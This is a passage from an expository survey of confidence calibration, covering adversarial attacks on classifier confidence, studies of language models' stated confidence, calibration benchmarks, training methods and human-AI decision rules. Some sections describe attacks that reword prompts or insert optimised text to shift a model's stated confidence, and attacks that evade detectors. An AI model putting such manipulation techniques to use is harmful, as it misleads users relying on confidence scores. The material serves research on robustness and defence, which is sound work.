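| Random | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

The third aim does the most damage in theory. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. A right answer can have a confidence as low as about 1/K, which leaves a gap of 1 − 1/K, and a wrong answer can have a confidence of 1, which leaves a gap of 1. The highest possible ECE is therefore

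q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K,

or 0.991 for the ResNet. The actual attack reached 0.606 within its limited number of steps.

Most of the increase in ECE came from lowering the confidence of right answers. Since these networks are usually right, raising their confidence barely changes ECE, and it even improved the ViT's ECE because that network had been underconfident. But ECE is a poor guide to the harm here. When the attack raised the ResNet's mean confidence to 0.996, at most 4% of its answers could have had confidence below 0.9. The network got 11.9% of the images wrong, so at least two-thirds of its errors must have had confidence of 0.9 or higher. A user with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of those errors, while the attack that lowered confidence would mainly have caused unnecessary checks.

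Obadinma and colleagues also found these attacks harder to detect than ordinary adversarial examples. One detector perfectly separated ordinary adversarial examples from clean CIFAR-100 images in one test, but did little better than chance when the attack only raised confidence. Images made to lower the ViT's confidence had a weaker effect on the ResNet, raising its ECE from 0.051 to between 0.104 and 0.196, depending on how much the attacker knew about the ViT.

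The researchers then tested defences against the third type of attack. These are the results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Splines | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling and splines, which had given the lowest ECE on clean images, offered no protection. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, helped somewhat but made the network less accurate. Three published networks designed to resist adversarial examples had an ECE of only 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but their ECE was already 0.14 to 0.19 without it, and their accuracy was at most 0.69.

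Compression scaling, the researchers' own method, raises low confidence scores into a narrow, high range, on the assumption that the classifier is usually right. It gave the lowest ECE after the attack in most of their tests. But the attack works by giving wrong answers higher scores than right ones, and raising the low scores does not correct that order. The defence brings average confidence closer to accuracy, much as a constant score would, but does not help a user decide which answers to check.

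### Attacks on what language models say about their confidence

A language model's answer can also include a confidence, given in words or numbers. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower this stated confidence by slightly rewording prompts without changing their meaning. Two such attacks on GPT-4o lowered the stated confidence on 38% and 47% of the questions, by about 11 or 12 percentage points on those questions. The attacks also changed 13% and 25% of the answers that had been right, so unlike the image attacks, they did not affect confidence without also affecting accuracy.

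In another test, the researchers added optimised text to the instructions that precede the question. This lowered the average confidence of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, by 10 points across 12 combinations of question set and prompting method, and by almost 30 points in the worst one. For GPT-3.5 the average drop was under 2 points. Random words on the theme of uncertainty had almost no effect on either model, so Llama's drop was due to the search for effective text.

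Common defences did not work well. Rewording each prompt before passing it to the model changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of unattacked prompts, depending on the setup. Filters for suspicious text missed most of the attacked prompts.

Two other results in the study are more relevant to overconfidence. When the researchers used adversarial texts designed to cause wrong answers, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. When they deleted words from a question one by one, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even after most of the words were gone. High stated confidence in an answer to a question missing most of its content resembles a high softmax score for a fooling image. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of these effects may be quite different in current models.

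### Worst cases and averages

These findings are compatible with a low ECE, because ECE measures calibration on average over a population of inputs, while a search for fooling inputs targets exceptions outside that population or in rare parts of it. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, while the usual test set of handwritten digits has 10,000 images. A network could be perfectly calibrated on all the images anyone will ever photograph and still be certain and wrong about vastly many others.

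The effect of an adversarial change clearly depends on how it was chosen, not just on its size. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) compares deliberate changes to CIFAR-10 images with random noise of the same maximum size. Deliberate changes of at most 0.02 per pixel, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, made a network's average confidence exceed its accuracy by 0.85, while random noise had a much smaller effect. The paper also includes a photograph of a Samoyed that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with 40.1% confidence. One small change made the network answer "Eskimo dog" with 76% confidence, and another left the answer correct but lowered the confidence to 2.3%. The paper is an unfinished draft with empty results tables, so its results are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

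Unrecognisable or unfamiliar images can often produce high-confidence errors without anyone searching for ones that fool the network. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained had a mean confidence of 0.825 on random noise and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. Its ten classes are all animals and vehicles, so every answer was wrong. The network was therefore overconfident on average on these two sets of images, neither of which was in its calibration test.

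Some recent research seeks a guarantee instead of an average. *CalCErt* (2026) notes that testing a model with known attacks cannot prove that it has no other weaknesses. It instead estimates how fast a medical image classifier's confidence can change as the image changes. For example, if confidence can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, an alteration of size 0.5 can change it by at most 0.05. The paper combines such limits with calibration measurements to bound the miscalibration in each bin under small alterations. The bound depends on the accuracy of the estimated rate of change, and it does not cover fooling images, which may lie far from any real scan.

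Another approach gives the user every class whose probability is above a threshold, instead of one answer with a score. The developer chooses the threshold on held-out data so that, say, 90% of these sets contain the true class. This guarantee is also an average over inputs like the held-out ones, so an attack can break it. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) proposes attacking the held-out data as well. The true classes then get lower probabilities, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger. In their analysis, the share of sets containing the true class stays near the target, for example between 87% and 93%, for a range of attack strengths. Attacking the held-out data more strongly shifts that range of strengths upwards but does not widen it, so the developer still has to guess roughly how strong the real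 attack will be.

### What a user can infer from the score alone

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers a day with a confidence of 0.99, and 990 of them are right. Someone then starts submitting inputs made to fool the classifier, and it always answers them wrongly with the same confidence of 0.99.

| Fooling inputs per day | Answers scored 0.99 | Share of them right |
|---|---|---|
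| 0 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 1,010 | 98.0% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 49.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the reliability of a 0.99 score depends on how many of the inputs are constructed to fool it. A user who sees only the score cannot know that number. Ten fooling inputs a day hardly affect the average, but they may be the most important inputs, such as attempts to get past a face recognition system.

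A calibrated score is therefore good evidence when the inputs resemble the test data and nobody gains from an error. This is usually true for a radiologist reading scans from the hospital's own machine, but not for an administrator who relies on a spam filter or an identity check, because people can keep submitting inputs until one gets a high score. The administrator needs other evidence, and the useful kind depends on the type of input. A user can catch static labelled as a starfish just by looking at the image, but the alteration to the panda isn't visible, so the user would have to recognise the animal without the classifier's help.

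## How accurate language models' stated confidence is

People now use language models for many tasks that once needed a purpose-built classifier. For example, a current index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests them on decisions about résumés, receipts and invoices. Calibration results for image classifiers do not carry over to these models, because a language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, and no single softmax output covers its whole answer. Most users also see only the text, not the probabilities behind it.

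Developers publish little about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the documents released with nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

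A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives every possible token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" works much like a classifier's confidence score. For longer answers, researchers have to combine several token probabilities into one score. If an answer has four tokens with probability 0.9 each, their product is 0.66 and their geometric mean is 0.9. Many researchers use the geometric mean because the product shrinks as answers get longer, even if they are no less likely to be right.

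A language model can also state its confidence in words or numbers when asked. This works with any model, but the stated number is generated text and may not match the token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small open models stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token probability and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), ECE on multiple-choice questions in African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two ECEs were about equal.

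Other studies favour stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that one reason for the disagreement is that an answer's token probability depends on the prompt. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each model's answer and stated confidence fixed while measuring the answer's token probability after different prompts. That probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. Token probabilities were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20, the choice of prompt determined whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE.

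The prompt also affected discrimination, which researchers often measure by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones. AUROC was 0.702 for stated confidence, while for token probabilities it rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the original prompt. A claim that one kind of confidence is better therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt.

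### The effect of training on human feedback

Companies turn a pretrained model into an assistant partly by training it on human feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that this training made the model's token probabilities less well calibrated. This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues that training with log loss produces calibration and later training for other goals can undo it.

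It is less clear how training models with human feedback affects their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in early work, these models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities but was still too high. It also reports that small models trained to follow instructions state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Human feedback may contribute to this if people prefer answers that sound sure.

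### Multiple-choice questions and a human tester

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 200 questions, written for the benchmark and kept private, had four options each. They covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was right. One human volunteer took the same test once, with internet access and one minute per question.

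The next table shows some of the results. The last column is A × (1 − A), the Brier score each model would have got by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy A.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
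| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models had slightly lower Brier scores than the human, partly because they got more answers right. Compared with stating the same confidence for every answer, the human's confidence lowered the Brier score by 0.103, Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.040. The human was therefore better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, although one volunteer is too few to represent people in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than a constant, and Flash-Lite's was much worse.

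The researchers also compare the models with someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. This baseline is harder to beat than it seems because a random guess is usually wrong, which makes its outcome fairly predictable. Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have scored worse than the baseline if it had always stated a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

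Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Flash-Lite, among the newest Google models tested, had the worst score of all. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures do not describe their current best models.

### Answers drawn from documents

In September 2026, Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* audited models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model searched a folder with software tools, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The table gives averages over three runs for two of the models, calculated from the audit's results for each range of confidence.

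| Model and folder | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by 16 to 19 percentage points. When given only the relevant documents, it stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers, so a user could hardly have told from the scores which ones to check. Fable 5 was close to calibrated overall in that easier condition, but it was right on only 13 of the 20 answers where its confidence was in the 80s. With the full folder, it was overconfident by about 8 points.

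These gaps are uncertain because Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers for their format, such as a differently written date, which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full-folder condition had a confidence of at least 80, but a provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. Many confident errors remained under every grading he tried.

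### Research conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence scores can be badly calibrated and still rank cases usefully. In August 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its probability for each. The model then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated, and checked the successful proofs with the proof checker Lean.

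| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model solved only 9 of the 87 problems (0.103), but its mean stated probability of 0.617 implied about 54 solutions. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Giving every problem a probability of 0.103 would have produced a better Brier score of 0.093.

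Unlike that constant, though, the model's probabilities helped in choosing problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems for which it stated a probability of at least 0.75, whereas it would be expected to solve fewer than two of 17 problems picked at random. A mathematician could therefore use the scores to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

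There were only nine successes, and they were not independent, because one argument settled three related problems and another settled two. By a standard approximation, the AUROC of 0.714 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the ranking could be much better or worse than estimated. The model also kept only problems with estimates above 0.5, which probably exaggerated its overconfidence. If its estimates contained random errors, this selection would favour problems whose chances it had overestimated.

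### What depends on the questions and the prompt

Whether a language model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

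To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% and it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but not by enough. The same models could therefore look overconfident or underconfident overall, depending on the mix of questions. Models that write out long reasoning before answering did better, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others.

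The requested format also affects stated confidence. When asked for a probability in the age test, models without long reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, so their scores were too coarse to show small differences in confidence. An attacker can also lower stated confidence by rewording the prompt. Confidence expressed in words such as "probably" is harder still to assess. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive the written reasoning sounded with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The match was poor, but the estimates also disagreed with each other about the same text.

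### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Some tests measure how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 factual questions, any of which the model may decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis currently reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, one of the lowest. The rate does not measure what share of the model's answers are wrong or how accurate its stated confidence is.

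The hallucination rate depends on when a model answers instead of declining, while calibration depends on the confidence it states in its answers. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. If it answers them all with 30% confidence and gets 30 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it declined none of the 70 questions it missed. If it declines all 100, its hallucination rate is zero and there is no stated confidence to test. A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines most hard questions, yet state 99% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time.

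### Training models to state better confidence

Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. One existing method, RLCR, uses the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score, so confident errors cost the most.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why this reward often works poorly. Reinforcement learning learns only from what the model actually writes, and the three small models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. In their analysis, the training update for a confidence value is

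π × (u − J),

where π is the probability that the model states this value, u is the value's average reward and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right 20% of the time, and it always states either 0.95 or 0.2. If it states 0.2 half the time, the update towards 0.2 is about 0.14. If it does so only 1% of the time, the update is about 0.006, so the model barely learns to use the better value.

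The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.7 for the right ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so it learns to use the whole range of confidence values. It learns confidence from both right and wrong answers, but reasoning only from the right ones.

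The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of general questions unlike its training data. The table shows the averages.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |

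Combining CalibSFT with reinforcement learning more than halved ECE without reducing accuracy. CalibSFT alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination, and adding reinforcement learning then raised discrimination above its original level. But the final Brier score of 0.232 is only slightly better than the 0.248 that would result from always stating a confidence equal to the average accuracy.

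*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) had a similar limit. It trained a model to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The smaller model it tested answered only 5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly. Its ECE on those questions was 0.296, compared with 0.464 for the best competing method. The model was much less overconfident, but its stated confidence was still far too high for a user to take literally.

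## What a confidence score can do for a decision maker in theory

When a person has to choose between their own answer and an AI's, and all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to follow the AI whenever its answer is more likely to be right. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) state the same rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* for systems that assign each case to either a person or a model. The AI's probability of being right comes from its confidence score, while the person's has to come from their self-confidence.

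### Where to switch

Take the earlier classifier, whose 1,000 answers fall into three groups, and a person who gets 72% of the cases right in every group.

| Original score | Recalibrated score | Cases | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 500 | 440 | 360 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 300 | 210 | 216 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 200 | 112 | 144 |

With the recalibrated scores, the person follows the AI only in the top group, where 0.88 is above 0.72, and gets 800 cases right. The AI alone would get 762 right and the person alone 720. With the original scores, the person also follows the AI in the middle group, because 0.75 is above 0.72, and gets 794 right. The top group's original score is further off than the middle group's, by 0.07, but this doesn't change the person's decision because 0.95 and 0.88 are both above 0.72.

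*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted decisions (not the satellite-image study with the same short title), defines the switch point as the score at which the AI and the person are equally accurate. Anyone who knew that this point lay between 0.75 and 0.95 on the original scale could get all 800 cases right without recalibrated scores. With calibrated scores, the switch point equals the person's accuracy, so a newcomer can find it without a long record of the AI's results.

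### When mistakes have different costs

Many decisions have one kind of mistake that is much worse than the other. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, F the cost of an unnecessary test and M the cost of missing the disease. Testing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not testing has an expected cost of pM. Testing is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing the disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, the doctor should test any patient whose probability of disease is above a threshold of 0.1. That includes a patient who is 85% likely to be healthy, since the probability of disease is still 0.15.

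Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version of this threshold and applies the idea to credit cards. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the payment. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

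A miscalibrated score leads to the wrong choice when the score and the true probability lie on opposite sides of the threshold. In the next table, a model's scores are 0.10 too low for every patient. An unnecessary test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed disease as a loss of 9.

| Score | Patients | Ill | Choice at threshold 0.1 | Cost of this choice | Cost of the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
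| 0.05 | 400 | 60 | No test | 540 | 340 |
| 0.30 | 600 | 240 | Test | 360 | 2,160 |

The error changes the decision only for the lower group, but following the model now costs 900, more than the 700 it would cost to ignore the model and test everyone. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves that following a model beats treating everyone exactly when the share of ill patients among those left untreated is below the threshold. Here that share is 15%. Following a model beats treating no one exactly when the share of ill patients among those treated is above the threshold. Models that underestimate risk tend to do worse than treating everyone, especially at low thresholds, and models that overestimate it tend to do worse than treating no one, especially at high thresholds.

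For a fixed decision, calibration matters most near the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, when higher scores mean higher risk, a score is at least as useful as every recalibrated version of itself if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. A model with a low ECE can still be badly miscalibrated at the threshold a doctor uses.

### A calibrated score that does not help

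Now suppose the AI reports a confidence of 0.70 in every case. The cases come in two equally common types, which differ in how accurate the AI and the person are.

| | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 90% | 70% |
| Type B | 50% | 75% |
| All cases | 70% | 72.5% |

The score of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, since the AI is right 70% of the time. Always following the AI gives an accuracy of 70%, and never following it gives 72.5%. Following it on type A and ignoring it on type B gives 82.5%, but the person cannot tell from the score which type a case is. A person whose self-confidence is 0.725 on every case would never follow the AI. Even a person who knew their own accuracy on each type would find that it equals the AI's score on type A, although following the AI there would add 20 percentage points to their accuracy on those cases.

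If the AI reported 0.90 on type A and 0.50 on type B, it would also be calibrated, and the simple rule would give the full 82.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues describe this as a difference in how predictors group cases. A calibrated predictor gives each case the average for its group, which may be the whole population, a type of case or, at the extreme, a single case. Overall calibration does not guarantee that the groups are fine enough to show where the AI is better than the person.

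Some real models have a milder form of this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on some of its datasets the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The paper suggests that better calibration methods would help, but relabelling the scores would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Two calibrated parties

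It may seem safer to compare two calibrated numbers and follow whichever party is more confident. In a two-class problem, this works if the AI and the person make their errors independently within each class. Suppose both classes are equally common, the AI is 80% confident, the person is 60% confident, and they disagree. The chance that the AI is the one who is right is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73.

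Without independence, the same rule can fail badly, as in these 1,000 cases:

| Cases | AI's confidence | Person's confidence | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Both |
| 150 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Only the person |
| 150 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Only the AI |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Neither |

Both parties are calibrated. The AI, for example, is right in 600 of the 750 cases where its confidence is 0.8 and in 150 of the 250 where it is 0.6. Each party alone is right in 75% of cases. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so following the more confident party gives the right answer in only 60% of cases.

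*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two or more parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer does worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Averaging the probabilities and taking a majority vote are both such rules. The one exception is that a rule can safely follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, because nothing another party believes can change a probability of 0 or 1.

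The theorem shows that any guarantee has to come from something besides calibration. Peng and colleagues name two possibilities: independent errors, and data on how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. In the example above, someone with such data would learn to follow the less confident party whenever the two disagree, and would get 90% right. That example is contrived, and the theorem does not show how common the bad situations are.

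### When trust rises with the score

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that, with a calibrated score, the best policy can be to trust an AI more when its confidence is lower, though most people would find this absurd.

They consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. The AI's score and the doctor's self-confidence are now probabilities that treatment will help, not that an answer is right. They call a doctor rational if a doctor who treats at one pair of confidences would also treat if either or both were higher. They prove that for some distributions of cases, every doctor who is rational in this sense makes worse decisions than the best possible policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's self-confidence rises with the true probability.

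The smallest example in their proof has six equally common combinations of confidence. The next table fills in this example with illustrative numbers for the actual chance that treatment helps.

| Doctor's self-confidence | AI's score 0.4 | AI's score 0.5 | AI's score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | – | – |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| High | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The AI's scores are calibrated because each one equals the average of its column. The doctor's self-confidence is informative too, since the row averages rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.6. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to treat in every cell where the chance is 0.8, which makes 80% of decisions right. But a highly confident doctor would then have to treat at a score of 0.4, hold back at 0.5 and treat again at 0.8. At best, a rational doctor can treat in all three high-confidence cells and in the medium-confidence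 cell with a score of 0.5, which makes 70% of decisions right.

The difficulty arises because the AI's scores are right on average across the doctor's levels of confidence, but not within each level. This can happen even if the AI computes the exact probability from all the data it has. A doctor who has talked to the patient has information that the AI lacks, so the doctor may be confident about one patient and doubtful about another even when the AI has identical data on both.

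### Human-alignment and multicalibration

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. An AI's scores are perfectly aligned with a person's self-confidence if the actual chance of a positive outcome never falls when either confidence rises and the other does not fall. In symbols, with h for the person's self-confidence and b for the AI's score,

P(positive | h, b) ≤ P(positive | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

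The table violates this condition in the row for high self-confidence, where the chance drops from 0.8 to 0.2 as the AI's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Under perfect alignment, there is always an optimal policy in which trust rises with the score. If the scores violate alignment by only a small amount α, the loss is also small. When both mistakes are equally bad, the share of right decisions under a suitable rational policy is at most 2.5α below the optimum, which is 5 percentage points for α = 0.02.

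Developers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means calibration within each of several groups as well as overall. Researchers first proposed it to make predictions fair to different groups of people. Here each group consists of the cases where the person has the same level of self-confidence. For example, among all the cases where the doctor's self-confidence is high, treatment should help 40% of the patients scored 0.4. The percentage helped should also match the score for every other score and level of self-confidence.

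This secures alignment because, if the scores are calibrated within every level, the actual chance at any pair (h, b) is b. When neither confidence falls, b does not fall, so the actual chance doesn't either. In the table, a multicalibrated AI would report 0.2 or 0.8 in each cell, and the doctor could make the best decision every time by treating when the score is above 0.5.

The AI therefore needs the doctor's level of self-confidence before it gives its score, and most systems do not collect this. It also needs more data. One method applies histogram binning separately at each level of self-confidence, so three levels and eight bins require 24 estimates instead of eight.

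This type of multicalibration can use only the information in the person's self-confidence. In the example where the AI's score was always 0.70, it would split the score into 0.90 and 0.50 if the person felt less sure on type A than on type B. If the person felt equally sure on both, the score would stay at 0.70 and be as unhelpful as before.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared their theory with 15,063 recorded predictions by 471 people, who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. On the city photographs, the AI's scores were almost perfectly aligned with people's self-confidence. This was the only task where people's confidence after seeing the AI's score separated the two classes better than the score alone. The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the four tasks differ in many other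 ways. A later card-game experiment varied alignment within a single task.

### Learning when to trust

The best policy helps a person little if they cannot discover it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines how much benefit a person must lose while learning from experience. It measures this loss as regret, the total benefit lost over T decisions compared with making the best decision every time.

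Without any assumption about alignment, a learner has to work out the right decision separately for each pair of confidences. With four levels of self-confidence and ten AI scores, that means 40 separate questions. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to

√(number of self-confidence levels × number of AI scores × T).

Under perfect alignment, the best policy has a single threshold for each level of self-confidence, and the learner treats whenever the AI's score is above it. The learner now has only four thresholds to find, and every past case at the same level of self-confidence helps to locate one. The researchers give a method whose regret grows no faster than

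√(number of self-confidence levels × T × log T).

Increasing the number of possible AI scores no longer slows the learner down. The formulas leave out constant factors, so a hospital cannot use them to calculate how many patients a new doctor would need.

The researchers also ran their method on data from the card game and the four tasks above. It learned faster than a method that treated every pair separately, except when predicting income, where the scores were the most misaligned. Rough alignment was enough, meaning that at most levels of self-confidence, the chance of a positive outcome roughly rose with the AI's score. But the learner was an algorithm working through people's recorded confidences, and people themselves may learn more slowly. The proof also assumes that the AI stays the same and that the learner finds out the outcome of every decision, but a bank never finds out whether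 an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

### Why the person and the AI must err on different cases

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. The possible gain depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, and someone always picks the right answer when at least one of them has it. If the person is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, the combined accuracy is still 80%. If their errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94%. If they never err on the same case, it is 100%.

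Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suggest that overlap between human and AI errors partly explains why many earlier studies found no complementary performance, where a team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. In those studies, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so people may have had few chances to catch a mistake. Bansal and colleagues add that even a much weaker partner can be useful if its errors are independent of the other's.

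Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether combining a person with an AI will succeed. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) give an example in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* with two equally common types of case. The numbers are average losses, so lower is better, and the combined loss on each type is a weighted average of the person's loss and the AI's.

| | Person's loss (type 1, type 2) | AI's loss (type 1, type 2) | Weight on the person (type 1, type 2) | Combined loss |
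|---|---|---|---|---|
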